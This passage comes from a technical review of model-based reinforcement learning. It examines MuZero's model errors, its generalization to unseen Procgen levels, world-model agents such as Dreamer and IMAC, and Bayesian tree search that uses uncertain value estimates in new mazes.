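Whether they cancel depends on how closely the errors are related. If each error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ errors has a standard deviation of

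$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ and 50 simulations, this is 0.04 if the errors are unrelated but 0.21 if their correlation is 0.5. More simulations would hardly help in the second case, because the result can't fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. On a new maze, errors within one corridor probably share a cause, such as an encoding error at a dead end. The earlier fork was an extreme case of such shared error.

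The experiment also doesn't measure errors in the value function, which matter most on a new level. It compares the unrolled model's value with the network's value for the real position, not with the true value, so if both are wrong by the same amount, the measured error is zero. The recorded games also follow the agent's own moves, where He and colleagues found the model most accurate. The results therefore show that search can tolerate some drift in the model along familiar lines of play, but not that search corrects a mistaken value function.

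Extra search also affected playing strength differently across games. More simulations helped in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance declined once the search used thousands of simulations. The agents had trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move.

### Is the training loss to blame?

Some of the model's errors might come from the loss itself. Voelcker and colleagues call a loss calibrated if minimizing it never selects a wrong solution when a correct one is available. They argue that the MuZero loss is uncalibrated for stochastic models, which draw the next state at random, because the expected loss includes an extra term equal to the variance of the predicted values. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model that reproduces both outcomes correctly incurs an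 extra loss of 0.25, so training favors a model whose predictions vary too little.

Voelcker and colleagues find that MuZero's loss is calibrated for deterministic models, which standard MuZero uses. The agents that He and colleagues studied were also trained in deterministic environments. Those agents' model errors must therefore come from something other than a miscalibrated loss, such as narrow data, limited networks or incomplete training.

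Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, if the functions involved are continuous, a deterministic model can in principle predict the correct expected value one step ahead in a random environment. This qualifies the earlier explanation for Minipacman, where a model that predicts a single future seemed unable to handle random ghosts. The model's hidden state could have a value halfway between those of the possible outcomes, rather than represent one particular ghost position. The proof covers only one step and doesn't show that training will find such a model, so predictions along long branches may still be wrong.

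In control experiments by Voelcker and colleagues, stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on simulated dogs, even though the simulator is deterministic. They suggest that randomness in the model makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors. The advantage was smaller for humanoids, where a deterministic model did best overall.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, identify a different weakness in how MuZero learns dynamics. They study a classical control problem with linear dynamics, where the cost depends on squared distances in the hidden state. Rotating or reflecting the hidden state does not change this cost, so a model that predicts only the next cost can get it right while placing the next state in the wrong coordinates.

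For example, suppose the cost is the squared length of a two-number state. The correct next state is (3, 4), but the model predicts (4, 3). Both states have a cost of 25, so the one-step loss is zero. The error appears only on the second step: if the next action adds 1 to the first number, the true cost becomes 32 and the predicted cost 34. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend predicting several steps ahead or aligning the coordinates in some other way. MuZero's five-step unroll is a form of multi-step prediction, which may help explain why Guei and colleagues' Atari models stayed aligned for five steps and then drifted.

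With this correction, Tian and colleagues prove that a MuZero-style method finds a nearly optimal controller from a finite amount of data, generated by random control inputs that push the system in every direction. MuZero's own data come from a policy that becomes more selective as it improves, so they lack this coverage when the search has to evaluate an alternative action. To include actions outside the policy's usual behavior, *Back on Track* trains its model on separate play data as well as the policy's own runs.

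## MuZero on unseen Procgen levels

Anand and colleagues (ICLR 2022) tested MuZero on unseen levels of all 16 Procgen games, whereas the studies of MuZero's learned model used tasks with no held-out levels and the Minipacman experiments covered only one game. In the hard setting, each agent trained on 500 levels of one game for 30 million frames, then played levels drawn from all those the generator can produce.

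Anand and colleagues used the Reanalyse version of MuZero, which searched with 50 simulations per decision. They took the network design and settings from earlier work on Atari and did not tune them for Procgen.

### A Q-learning agent built from the same parts

To measure what planning contributes, Anand and colleagues built a second agent from MuZero's code, with the same network architecture and replay strategy, and trained it by Q-learning. This method learns $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterward. Its training target combines five observed rewards with an estimate of the rest:

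$$Q_{\text{target}}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^5 \max_a Q_\xi(s_{t+5},a)$$

Here $Q_\xi$ is a copy of the network, updated only every 100 steps during training. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q$, apart from an occasional random action for exploration.

The agent isn't entirely model-free, because it computes $Q(s,a)$ as a predicted reward plus the discounted value of a predicted next state, to stay close to MuZero's design. Its dynamics function is trained to predict only that one step. Choosing the action with the highest $Q$ therefore amounts to a one-step lookahead with a learned model, much like the One-Step variant in Hamrick and colleagues' experiment.

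Two further controls change only what the Q-learning agent learns to predict, and neither uses tree search. One trains its dynamics function over five steps, as MuZero does. The other also learns to reconstruct images.

The table gives mean normalized scores over the 16 games. Each score is the median over three training seeds, or five for MuZero and MuZero with reconstruction.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Lowest and highest seed, new levels |
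|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Q-learning + five-step model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44–0.47 |
| Q-learning + five-step model + reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45–0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.48–0.55 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.75 |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61–0.65 |
| MuZero + self-prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.57–0.64 |

MuZero scored 0.50, slightly above the best earlier result of 0.485, which came from a model-free method designed for generalization and trained on 200 million frames. The 0.015 difference is smaller than the spread between MuZero's own seeds, but MuZero needed less than a sixth of the data. PPO, also trained on 200 million frames, scored 0.22.

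Learning to predict five steps ahead raised the Q-learning agent's score from 0.36 to 0.45, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to MuZero. The agent never used those longer predictions to choose an action, so the benefit must come from training, probably because it produces a better internal representation. Adding reconstruction raised the Q-learning agent's score to 0.54, above plain MuZero's, although the ranges across seeds overlap.

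### What the step from 0.45 to 0.50 contains

The Q-learning agent with a five-step model is the closest control to MuZero, but the two still differ in several ways:

- MuZero trains a policy prior to match the visit counts of its search. The Q-learning agent has no such prior.
- Search chooses MuZero's actions during training, so the two agents learn from different states.
- The Q-learning target takes a maximum over estimated action values, which favors overestimates. MuZero's value target doesn't.
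- At test time MuZero searches with 50 simulations, while the Q-learning agent looks one step ahead.

Anand and colleagues use "planning" to mean the combination of acting with the model, training on simulated data and using losses computed with the model. They found that this combination helps on new levels, but their result doesn't show how much of the help comes from test-time search.

Test-time search could have contributed more than the 0.05 gain, or it could have hurt performance. For example, it might have added 0.15 while training with search lost 0.10, or the reverse. Switching search off only at test time would distinguish these cases, but Anand and colleagues didn't do this, and no later study appears to have done it on held-out Procgen levels.

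The closest experiment used Atari, with the same games in training and testing. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* tested each of several training losses with several ways of choosing actions from the trained network. Using MCTS to choose actions at evaluation improved the score for every training loss, including for agents trained without search, which the five-variant study did not test. The training loss also mattered a great deal. When every agent used search at evaluation, the one trained on search targets scored 265.3, and the best of the others scored 172.5.

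On Procgen, MuZero's combined advantage over its closest control fell from 0.12 on training levels to 0.05 on new levels. With reconstruction added to both agents, it fell from 0.09 to 0.03. If search corrected many of the errors that networks make on new levels, the advantage should have grown.

This is only weak evidence against test-time search, because the training scores may not be comparable. The Q-learning agent with a model scored 0.61 on training levels and 0.72 on new ones in FruitBot, and it scored 0.53 and 0.68 in Chaser. New levels are unlikely to be that much easier, so the training scores probably include the Q-learning agent's random exploratory actions, which would make MuZero's lead on training levels look larger than it was.

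The results also varied between games, which the mean does not show. MuZero scored higher than the Q-learning agent with a model in 13 games and tied in Heist, but it lost by 0.44 in Chaser and 0.41 in FruitBot. Without those two games, its average lead would be about 0.14. Its largest lead was 0.44 in Miner, where the player digs for diamonds under boulders that can fall. A few steps of lookahead could plausibly prevent deaths there, but better training targets could also teach the prior to avoid them.

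### Three losses that ask more of the model

Anand and colleagues trained MuZero with its own loss plus one of three self-supervised losses, which take their targets from the observations. Each self-supervised loss applies to the states the dynamics function predicts, so it trains the model as well as the encoder.

The reconstruction loss trains a decoder to turn a hidden state back into an image. It adds the average squared error over the image to the largest single error:

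$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}(X_i-Y_i)^2 + \max_i\,(X_i-Y_i)^2$$

The second term keeps the network from leaving out small objects. Suppose an enemy covers four pixels of a 64×64 color image, or 12 of its 12,288 color values. If the decoder gets all 12 wrong by 1, the largest possible error, the average error rises by only about 0.001, but the maximum error becomes 1.

With the contrastive loss, the model uses the current state and the actions taken to predict a short vector for a future frame, rather than the image itself. The loss is lower when the predicted vector is closer to the true frame's vector than to those of randomly chosen frames.

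Self-prediction (SPR) also predicts a vector for the future frame. A slowly updated copy of the network produces the target vector, and the loss penalizes the distance between the prediction and the target, with no wrong candidates to reject.

All three losses raised MuZero's mean score on new levels. With the contrastive loss, the agent also learned faster, matching plain MuZero's final score after 10 million frames, a third of the data. The table shows eight games in which the losses had very different effects. Every column except the first gives scores on new levels.

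| Game | MuZero, training levels | MuZero | + reconstruction | + contrastive | + self-prediction | Q-learning + model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.58 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Heist | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Jumper | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Climber | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Chaser | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
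| Plunder | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| FruitBot | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Dodgeball | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Jumper, Climber, Chaser and Plunder account for all of the average gain from the contrastive loss and from self-prediction. Over the other 12 games combined, both losses lowered the score slightly, mainly because of Dodgeball.

Even in those four games, the extra losses didn't always improve generalization in the strict sense. In Chaser and Plunder, plain MuZero did badly even on its training levels, so the extra loss helped it learn the game in the first place. Climber and Jumper are clearer cases of better generalization. In Jumper, the contrastive loss raised the score on new levels from 0.32 to 0.78, while the training score rose only from 0.75 to 0.89.

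An added loss could help MuZero by making its model more accurate and its search more reliable, or by giving the network a better representation, which could help with or without search. The reconstruction loss added an average of 0.07 to MuZero and 0.09 to a Q-learning agent that had a model but never searched a tree, which suggests that most of the benefit did not depend on search. Anand and colleagues did not add the other two losses to a Q-learning agent, so there is no such comparison for the larger gains from those losses.

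### New mazes remain unsolved

Maze is the game closest to the problem of an agent at an unfamiliar fork. Under Cobbe and colleagues' constants for the hard setting, a normalized score $x$ corresponds to a return of $4 + 6x$, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10. MuZero's training score of 0.58 is a return of about 7.5, so it solved roughly 75% of the mazes it had trained on. Its test score of −0.25 is a return of 2.5, so it solved 25% of new mazes.

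The Q-learning agent with a model solved about 17%. MuZero with reconstruction solved the most of any agent, about 29%. (Some Maze runs ended early, so all Maze scores date from 27 million frames.)

All seven agents did worse on new mazes than the blind policy that defines a score of zero, which solves about 40%.

A likely reason is that a blind agent wanders, and in a small maze it eventually reaches the cheese. An agent with a confident but wrong policy can step back and forth between the same two cells until time runs out. Sampling actions would break such a loop more often than always taking the most probable action, and sampling did much better in Heist in the 2026 comparison of action rules described earlier.

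A search that reached the cheese would also break the loop, but in most large mazes 50 simulations stop well short of it, so the search relies on value estimates that the network learned from other layouts. Tree search with a known model on Procgen Maze, covered in the next section, removes the model's errors but still relies on these estimates.

In Heist, MuZero's normalized score of −0.17 on new levels corresponds to an average return of 0.64 out of 10, not far above the zero return of an agent that never earns a reward. None of the three extra losses raised the normalized score above zero. The Q-learning agent with a model and reconstruction had the best score on new levels, 0.05. MuZero scored only 0.13 on its training levels, so poor generalization alone doesn't explain its low score on new ones.

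Jumper also requires the agent to find its way to a goal, but the results were quite different. The carrot is the only reward, so returns can again be converted to the share of levels solved. Plain MuZero reached the carrot in 39% of new levels, and MuZero with the contrastive loss reached it in 80%. The Q-learning agent with a model, which uses no tree search, went from 18% to 69% when it learned to reconstruct images.

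Jumper's screen includes a compass that shows the direction and distance to the carrot. A network that learns to read the compass can use it in any layout, which may be why better representations helped so much. Maze shows the cheese and the walls, but the agent has to work out the route. Lookahead should matter most in this kind of task, yet MuZero with search solved only a quarter of the levels.

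*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), a study of agents that learn by imitation, describes Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games for generalization. It reports that, until recently, methods did only slightly better than a random walk in these two games. MuZero's failure in them is therefore not unusual and doesn't by itself show that its search was harmful.

### Was the learned model to blame?

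MuZero does far worse than Q-learning in some games, which Anand and colleagues attribute to compounding model error. As evidence, they report that adding the reconstruction loss greatly improved MuZero in those games, and that images decoded from its hidden states showed what information the model had lost.

The images come from a separate decoder trained on MuZero's hidden states, without letting the decoder's errors change those states. In Chaser, a maze game modeled on Ms. Pacman, plain MuZero's hidden state kept precise information about the player's position at the current step but lost it when the model predicted five steps ahead. With the reconstruction loss, the position remained visible across several steps. The images from Climber, a platform game with flying monsters, showed a similar improvement in detail.

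The FruitBot scores fit this explanation well. In this game, a robot steers through gaps in walls and collects fruit while avoiding other objects. MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels, compared with 0.69 for plain Q-learning and 0.72 for Q-learning with a five-step model. Reconstruction raised MuZero's score by 0.26 but the model-based Q-learning agent's by only 0.03, as expected if an agent that searches gains more from a better model than one that doesn't.

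But in FruitBot, every Q-learning agent beat every MuZero agent, including MuZero with reconstruction. MuZero scored only 0.33 even on its training levels, so unfamiliar levels can't be the main cause of its poor performance.

Chaser fits less well. MuZero scored 0.24, above plain Q-learning's 0.17 but far below the 0.68 of Q-learning with a five-step model. Adding the reconstruction loss improved the decoded images but left the score at 0.24, while the contrastive loss and self-prediction raised it to 0.89. Both also train the dynamics function, so a poor model may still have caused MuZero's low score.

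Chaser also has enemies that make pseudorandom choices fixed by the level's seed. On a new level, their moves look random to the agent, much like those of the ghosts in Minipacman. This apparent randomness can't have been the main obstacle, since two of the MuZero variants did very well even though they predict only one future for each action.

In Climber, MuZero scored 0.42, higher than both plain Q-learning and the version with a five-step model, so planning did not put it behind them in this game. With the extra losses, MuZero scored between 0.76 and 0.87, which shows that its networks had been missing something important. Reconstruction also raised the Q-learning agent's score from 0.40 to 0.68, so MuZero's improvement doesn't show that bad search caused its low score.

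Even where model error is the right explanation, it could interfere with training or with search at test time. Bad searches during training give the prior bad targets and lead the agent into less useful states, so the trained network would be weak with or without search. Alternatively, the prior might be good, but test-time search might override it. Running MuZero's frozen prior in FruitBot without search would help separate these cases. Switching off test-time search would be an easy fix if the prior scored 0.6, but a score of 0.3 would mean that training has to change.

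### From ten levels to an unlimited supply

Anand and colleagues also changed the number of training levels and kept the search budget the same.

| Training levels | MuZero, training levels | MuZero, new levels | + reconstruction | + contrastive | + self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
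| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

When the number of training levels increased from ten to thousands, MuZero's training score barely changed, but its score on new levels rose from 0.07 to 0.68. The generalization gap shrank from 0.66 to 0.03. With only ten training levels, the agent learned almost nothing that helped it on new ones.

MuZero had the same search available in every row. With ten training levels, that search relied on the learned model and value function and fell far short of making up for the networks' weaknesses. It may still have helped a little, since the prior alone might have done even worse. But going from 100 to 500 training levels raised MuZero's score by 0.21, about four times its lead over the Q-learning agent with a model.

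This agrees with the Minipacman result, where the number of training mazes mattered more than the search budget. The Procgen evidence covers a more varied set of 16 games, but only one search budget.

The extra losses added only 0.02 to 0.06 with ten levels, but 0.11 to 0.18 with 100. Apparently a network that must predict more about its observations still needs enough different levels to learn what they have in common. With ten, it can reduce the extra loss by learning those levels in greater detail.

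Reconstruction gave its largest gain, 0.25, with unlimited levels. Those agents train and test on the same distribution, so the gain reflects better learning of the games rather than better transfer from a small sample. The ranking of the losses also changes with the number of training levels, with reconstruction first at 100 levels and last at 500.

Small differences in this table are weak evidence. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single seed per agent. With unlimited levels, MuZero and MuZero with reconstruction had two seeds each, and the other two variants had one each. Even with five seeds at 500 levels, the reconstruction agent's mean score ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, a wider spread than the gap between most of the methods. Scores rise with more training levels for all four agents, and by much more than this spread, so that is the safest conclusion from the experiment.

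Transfer was weaker when the task itself changed. MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on ten training tasks from Meta-World but only 26.5% of the time on new tasks. Reconstruction did not improve transfer to the new tasks.

### Procgen results in 2025 and 2026

Many recent Procgen papers use the easy setting with 200 training levels, which makes their results hard to compare with these scores. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* uses this setting with a model-free agent. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses it with model-free agents, trains them for 25 million steps and tests them only on levels not used in training. It reports that PPO still shows significant gaps between training and test scores in all the games.

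Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced DreamerV3, the best-known recent model-based agent, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). A revised account appeared in Nature in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 learns a world model that can also reconstruct observations, and it trains a policy and a value function on imagined sequences of 16 steps. When it plays, it samples each action from the policy without lookahead.

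On Procgen, Dreamer trained for 50 million frames and matched PPG, a tuned model-free algorithm, with a normalized mean of 66.0% to PPG's 64.9%. This result appears to be for the unlimited set of levels, because the same comparison includes published Rainbow scores, and Cobbe and colleagues obtained their Rainbow scores by training and testing on the full distribution. If so, the result measures how quickly Dreamer learns a varied game rather than how well it generalizes from a limited set of levels.

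The proper comparison in Anand and colleagues' work would then be the bottom row of the table, where MuZero scored 0.68 and MuZero with reconstruction scored 0.93 after 30 million frames. This shows that a high Procgen score can come from an agent that never searches before acting. It doesn't establish that MuZero is the better agent, because the two papers may differ in other settings and the MuZero figures come from two seeds.

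Dreamer's ablations also support the view that learning to predict observations is useful in itself. Over 14 tasks, its performance depended mostly on the reconstruction loss and much less on reward and value prediction, the main training signals for MuZero's model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tests Dreamer's successor, Dreamer 4, mainly on Minecraft rather than Procgen.

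Some newer model-based agents are tested on held-out levels. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on a million stored steps per game, from a mix of expert, half-trained and random play on 200 levels. They then froze the world model, trained a policy entirely on sequences it generated, and tested that policy on levels outside the 200. Their method, IMAC, returns more often to imagined starting points where the outcome was better than the agent's value function predicted.

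The table shows average returns on unseen levels, over three seeds, for the three games most relevant to finding a route. The second column shows results for the best of six methods that learned from the same recorded gameplay without a world model.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, no curriculum | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
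| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |

IMAC had the highest score in all seven games that Güzel and colleagues tested. The policy acts directly, so these gains come from using a model during training. Most of the improvement in the table came from choosing which imagined situations to practice, while replacing stored play with imagined play contributed less.

The absolute scores in the maze games are still low. IMAC's return of 5.41 means it solved about 54% of new mazes. Studies that train on 200 levels usually use the easy setting. If Güzel and colleagues did too, a blind policy would solve about 50%, and IMAC's normalized score would be 0.08 in Maze and −0.09 in Heist. MuZero's 25% came from the hard setting and different training data, so it can't be compared directly with IMAC's 54%.

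*Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) also uses a world model only for training. Its agents collected a million steps of real play from 200 easy levels in each of four games, trained for another million steps on dreamlike sequences from the frozen model, and then played the full distribution of levels. Neither this method nor IMAC searches before each action, so their results on new levels can't show whether search would have helped.

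## Searching with a correct model and an unreliable value function

In *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning*, Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues (2024) tested agents on Procgen mazes their networks had never seen. The agents searched before every action, using the game itself as the model. Procgen can save and restore a game's state, so the search can try an action, get the resulting image and go back.

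When the agent searches with a correct simulator, every simulated step is correct. If it still fails in a new maze, either the network's value estimates misled the search or the search budget ran out. In its Procgen test, MuZero solved only a quarter of the new mazes, and its failures could have come from the model, the values or both. Hamrick and colleagues also gave MuZero a simulator in Minipacman, mainly to see what a better model would add. Greshler and colleagues keep the simulator in every run and change how the search uses the network's estimates. Their design can show whether search can correct bad values on a new level, but it leaves out the errors a learned model would make there.

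### Value estimates with error bars

Suppose the search reaches a state with two actions, which the network values at 15 and 20. Standard MCTS keeps choosing the second action until the first action's exploration bonus outweighs the difference. Now suppose the first estimate is uncertain by 10 and the second by 2. The first action could easily be the better one, so the search should give it many more simulations. The search trees of AlphaZero and MuZero don't record how reliable each estimate is.

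In the method of Greshler and colleagues, the network describes each action by a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s,a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$. The standard deviation represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data rather than from chance in the game. One simulation of their Thompson Sampling Tree Search (TSTS) works as follows:

1. At the root, the search draws one random value for each action from that action's distribution and follows the action with the highest draw.
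2. It does the same at every state on the way down, until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.
3. The network supplies a distribution for each action in the new state.
4. The search works back up to the root. Each action on the path gets a new distribution, which is that of its reward plus the best value available in the next state.

With standard deviations of 10 and 2, the draw for the first action beats the draw for the second about 31% of the time. If both standard deviations were 2, it would do so only 4% of the time.

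The last step requires the distribution of a maximum. If the action values are independent, the probability that all of them lie below some number $x$ is the product of the separate probabilities:

$$P\left(\max_a Q(s,a) \le x\right) = \prod_a P\left(Q(s,a) \le x\right)$$

In the example, this maximum has a mean of about 22, which is higher than either estimate. That is a fair value if the agent will find out which action is better before choosing, but it is too high if the agent has to choose now. Greshler and colleagues found that choosing real moves by these distributions often worked badly, because the maximum inflates the value of uncertain states. In their main comparison, they use the distributions only to steer the search. The agent then makes the move leading to the branch with the highest expected return, counting the rewards along the branch and the mean estimate at its end.

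The independence assumption is doubtful in a maze, where neighboring cells often lead to the same dead end. Greshler and colleagues leave the dependent case as an open problem.

Their second algorithm, Bayes-UCB Tree Search (BTS), replaces the random draw with a quantile. The $\alpha$-quantile of a distribution is the number that a draw falls below with probability $\alpha$. At a state's $N$th visit, BTS compares the actions at

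$$\alpha = 1-(1-\alpha_0)\,e^{-(N-1)/\beta}$$

The best settings were $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 3$. With these, the search compares medians on the first visit, 82% quantiles on the fourth and 97.5% quantiles on the tenth, so it becomes more optimistic with more visits. If the two distributions in the example did not change, BTS would choose the second action on the first two visits. On the third, the quantiles would be 21.5 for the first action and 21.3 for the second, so BTS would choose the first.

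### The regret bound

Greshler and colleagues also prove a limit on how much effort TSTS wastes. Each simulation passes through one of the actions at the root. Its regret is the true value of the best root action minus the true value of the action it passed through. Over $T$ simulations, the expected total is at most

$$H R_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\mathcal{Z}|\;\mathcal{H}(z^*)\;T}$$

Here $H$ is the depth of the full tree, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of state-action pairs in the tree. $\mathcal{H}(z^*)$ is the entropy of the search's initial belief about where the best branch ends. It is zero if the belief is certain and $\log|\mathcal{Z}|$ if every pair is equally likely. Entropy appears because a simulation with high expected regret must also be informative about the best branch, and the entropy limits how much there is to learn.

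The bound is loose. Suppose only one of a tree's 100 state-action pairs has a reward, which is 1, and the search has 100 simulations. Searching in arbitrary order gives an average regret of 50. For TSTS with no prior knowledge, the bound is about 152, although the regret can't exceed 100. The bound drops below 50 only when the entropy is below 0.5, which requires putting about 94% of the probability on one pair if the rest is spread evenly.

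The expectation also averages over trees drawn from the search's own prior, so the guarantee applies to a network whose confidence is justified. The bound does not cover a network that is confidently wrong about a new maze, even though its entropy is also low.

### Results on new mazes

In the main experiment, Greshler and colleagues trained networks on 150 mazes and tested them on 500 others. They replaced Procgen's usual reward with −1 for every step until the agent reached the cheese, and counted a maze as solved if the agent got there. They generated the training targets with a standard network-guided tree search, which they call N-MCTS, using 250 simulations per move. After training, they ran every planner on the same frozen value estimates at a range of search budgets, and repeated this for six independently trained networks.

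For the Bayesian planners, they compared learned uncertainty with the true error of each estimate. They could compute this error because a shortest-path algorithm gives the exact value $Q^{\text{true}}$ of every move in a maze:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \left|\mu(s,a) - Q^{\text{true}}(s,a)\right|$$

In the published success-rate curves for Maze, all planners performed about equally well on the training mazes, and much better than on the new ones. The model was exact in both cases, so the drop must come from the network. Bad value estimates are therefore enough to make test-time search fail on a new level, even when the model predicts every move correctly.

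On the new mazes, all the Bayesian planners significantly outperformed N-MCTS when they used the true uncertainty. BTS did best, followed by two older quantile-style rules and then TSTS. With learned uncertainty, the planners no longer outperformed N-MCTS.

Some failures came from repeating the same wrong move. Adding randomness to the search or to the final move raised success rates, but the ranking of the methods stayed similar. One exception was a variant of N-MCTS that uses sequential halving to divide its simulations among the root actions, dropping the weaker actions in rounds. It did significantly worse than every other method.

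One maze illustrates how the known uncertainty helped. The cheese was 11 steps away, and each planner had 25 simulations.

| Action | Network's estimate | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −1.278 | −1.0 | 0.278 |
| Down | −3.030 | −3.0 | 0.030 |
| Right | −2.197 | −2.0 | 0.197 |
| Left | −2.375 | −2.0 | 0.375 |

N-MCTS spread its 25 simulations over all four actions. With four actions per state, the first two levels of the tree already hold 20 nodes, so an even search of this size stays far from the cheese. BTS chose up at the root in every simulation, was similarly focused deeper in the tree, and found the cheese within 25 simulations.

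The network had already ranked the correct move first in this maze. With the true uncertainty, the search could rule out the other three moves as safely worse and use its whole budget to look further ahead. Part of the gain on new mazes may therefore come from knowing where the network is right, rather than from correcting its mistakes.

N-MCTS also differs from MuZero in how it gets its policy prior, which limits the comparison. It has no separately trained prior and instead derives one from its value estimates, using a softmax with a temperature of 2. If the temperature divides the values in the usual way, the prior for going up in this maze is only about 38%. A prior trained on visit counts, as in MuZero, would probably be sharper, so it would waste fewer simulations when it is right but more when it is wrong.

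### How much the true uncertainty gives away

The true uncertainty contains more information than any realistic estimate of it, because it is defined so that the correct value always lies exactly one standard deviation above or below the network's value estimate. A planner that also knew the direction of each error would know the correct value of every move and wouldn't need to search.

BTS has nearly this information in some cases. The 84% quantile of a normal distribution lies one standard deviation above the mean. For any action the network undervalues, as it did all four in the example, that quantile is exactly the true value. BTS passes this level between the fourth and fifth visits to a state. The results with true uncertainty are better read as an upper limit on what uncertainty estimates could add than as a forecast.

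Greshler and colleagues tested how accurate the uncertainty estimates need to be by multiplying each true uncertainty by a random factor. BTS still significantly outperformed N-MCTS with errors of up to 20%.

The test is mild in that the search can still distinguish reliable estimates from unreliable ones. A factor between 0.8 and 1.2 turns an error of 0.375 into one between 0.30 and 0.45, and an error of 0.03 into one between 0.024 and 0.036. A network can also assign a small uncertainty to a value whose error is large, and the 20% figure gives little indication of how much of this BTS could tolerate.

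Knowing the uncertainty also helped the agent choose its real move. Greshler and colleagues had BTS pick the branch with the highest return at a chosen quantile, and low quantiles, which favor safe branches, gave significantly better results. Caution therefore helped when the agent had to act, even though optimism had helped the search explore. Chang and colleagues' pessimistic agent is cautious inside the search as well. Some of the benefit in the maze may again come from the exact errors, because subtracting one standard deviation from an overestimate gives the true value.

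### Why learned uncertainty failed in Maze but helped in Leaper

Greshler and colleagues tried two common ways to learn the uncertainty. In one, the network has an extra output for $\sigma$, trained with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(\mu - \hat Q)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\hat Q$ is the training target. A large $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for a wrong estimate but raises the first term, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ matches the typical squared error. The other method is an ensemble of five networks that start from different random weights, with the spread of their estimates as the uncertainty.

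Neither was accurate enough to improve planning in new mazes. But averaging the ensemble's five networks gave a better value estimate than a single network did, and this mainly helped N-MCTS in the new mazes.

A likely reason for the failure is that both methods learn only from the training mazes. The extra output learns to predict the network's error on levels the network has already fitted. The five networks in the ensemble were all trained on the same 150 mazes, so they may all assign a high value to the same wrong corridor in a new one.

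The result was different in Leaper, where a frog crosses busy roads and then a river by jumping between logs. Procgen's standard version has only a small generalization gap, so Greshler and colleagues divided the levels by difficulty. The 100 training levels had at most two road lanes and two river lanes, while the 100 test levels could have more. Generalizing to these levels is harder than generalizing to new layouts of the same type. The frog had 25 moves to reach the finish.

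BTS solved more than 85% of the test levels when it used true uncertainty, and it still significantly outperformed N-MCTS when it used learned uncertainty. Greshler and colleagues suggest that some of the uncertainty in Leaper comes from apparent chance, such as whether a new log will appear in the next frame. This uncertainty is similar on training and test levels, so the network can learn it.

The explanation also fits the use of an exact simulator. The network can't tell from the image whether a log is about to appear, but a deterministic game restored from a saved state will presumably produce the same log each time. The learned uncertainty then marks states where a few steps of lookahead can reveal what the image doesn't show. Search improved results on unseen Leaper levels, but this is weak evidence that a network can recognize its own mistakes in an unfamiliar layout. The networks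 lacked that ability in the Maze experiment, which tests it more directly.

### Search that needs no uncertainty estimate

A planner can recover from wrong values even without knowing where they are wrong. Tamassia and Böhmer also searched with an exact model and misleading networks. Their planner solved altered 8×8 mazes by following the highest value, reusing the search tree and blocking loops.

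Less exploration worked better in the tuning experiments, although unreliable networks might seem to call for more. Standard AlphaZero did best in the altered mazes with an exploration constant of 0 or 0.1, compared with 0.5 in training. Adding a large exploration bonus to the improved planner hurt it at small budgets, and building a new tree at every move hurt it more. Both losses shrank as the budget grew. Standard AlphaZero did better without the policy prior in some mazes where only one of the two gaps had moved, but it was still far behind the improved planner.

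As in the example where BTS found the cheese, the successful search concentrated its budget on a deep branch instead of spreading it over many shallow ones, and reached the real goal. The loop-blocking planner has to follow a wrong value estimate until searching further with the model reveals the error, which is practical only in small mazes. In a larger maze, a search with reliable uncertainty estimates could choose which branches to explore that deeply.

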